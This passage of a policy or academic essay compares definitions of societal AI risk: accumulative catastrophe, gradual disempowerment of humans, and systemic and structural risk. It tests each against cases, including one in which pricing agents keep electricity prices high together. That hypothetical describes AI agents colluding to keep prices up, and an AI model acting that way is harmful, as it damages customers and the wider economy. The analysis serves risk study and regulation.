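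Kasirzadeh describes disruptions that amplify one another, but the definition requires only that they build up. For example, a society that can absorb 20 units of damage and suffers 3 units a year can absorb only 2 more after six years. A shock of 3 units, which would have been harmless at the start, then destroys it, even though no disruption amplified another. The concept is about time and lost resilience, which the candidate definition does not mention.

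One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh's practical proposal is more persuasive. It combines central control for the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

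**Gradual disempowerment** is a loss of human influence over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does that work better, the need disappears. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some oil-rich states now. Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. For example, if people depend on the state for income, the state gains power over them.

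Kulveit and colleagues come close to the combined concept when they say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what it was told. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", the alignment of a whole civilisation of people and machines. But they describe a specific harm, and some of it can occur without interaction between AI systems. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine replaces them, even if that machine never communicates with another. Unlike Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, theirs also doesn't require a final shock.

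*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both scenarios and points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society with failing electricity grids and markets might also be unable to keep building AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, the economy may thrive while it stops serving people.

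### Which cases only the combined concept picks out

| Definition | Single-model case | Shared-model case | Interaction case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent: arises from interaction | No | No | Yes |
| Weakly emergent in Bedau's sense | No | No, because one line of calculation gives the joint risk | Probably, for whether particular agents reach high prices |
| Systemic in the capability-based sense | Yes | Only if the error is worse in the most advanced models | Probably not |
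| Systemic in the interaction-based sense | Only if the damage depends on links between networks | Yes, if lending suffers widely | Only if enough of the economy suffers |
| Candidate definition | No | No, unless the first losses cause others | Yes, if the damage is large and the models add to it |
| Structural risk | Mainly misuse | Partly: one lender's change would hardly matter, but the supplier could correct the model | Partly: high prices suit all the sellers, but any one of them could undercut the rest |
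| Accumulative risk | Could be the final shock | Could be one of the disruptions | At most a small disruption |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Only if people lose control of lending | Only if people lose influence over the economy |

The candidate definition accepts at most one of the three cases, and the original version of that case, with a few sellers on an online marketplace, is too small. A larger version would qualify if, for example, competing electricity suppliers all used agents built on ordinary language models, and the agents kept prices 20% too high across a whole country, causing factories to close, when simpler programs would have competed instead.

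The AI Act's definition probably excludes this harm, because the harm does not require the most advanced models. Structural risk is a poor fit, since one supplier could start a price war. Society can recover, so the harm is not an accumulative catastrophe, and people still own the companies and make the laws. The interaction-based sense from finance does include it, but groups it with the problem of the 100 lenders, which needs a different remedy. A supervisor could help the lenders by making them use different models. Lee's results suggest that this might not help the electricity customers, because prices in mixed markets were not significantly more competitive on average. If the threat of retaliation keeps electricity prices up, the supervisor might do better to limit how quickly each agent can observe and respond to its rivals' prices.

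The combined concept is therefore useful for a narrow set of harms that are large, recoverable and dependent on how AI agents respond to one another. The German petrol stations are the nearest real example. They meet the interaction condition, but their pricing software was not a general-purpose model.
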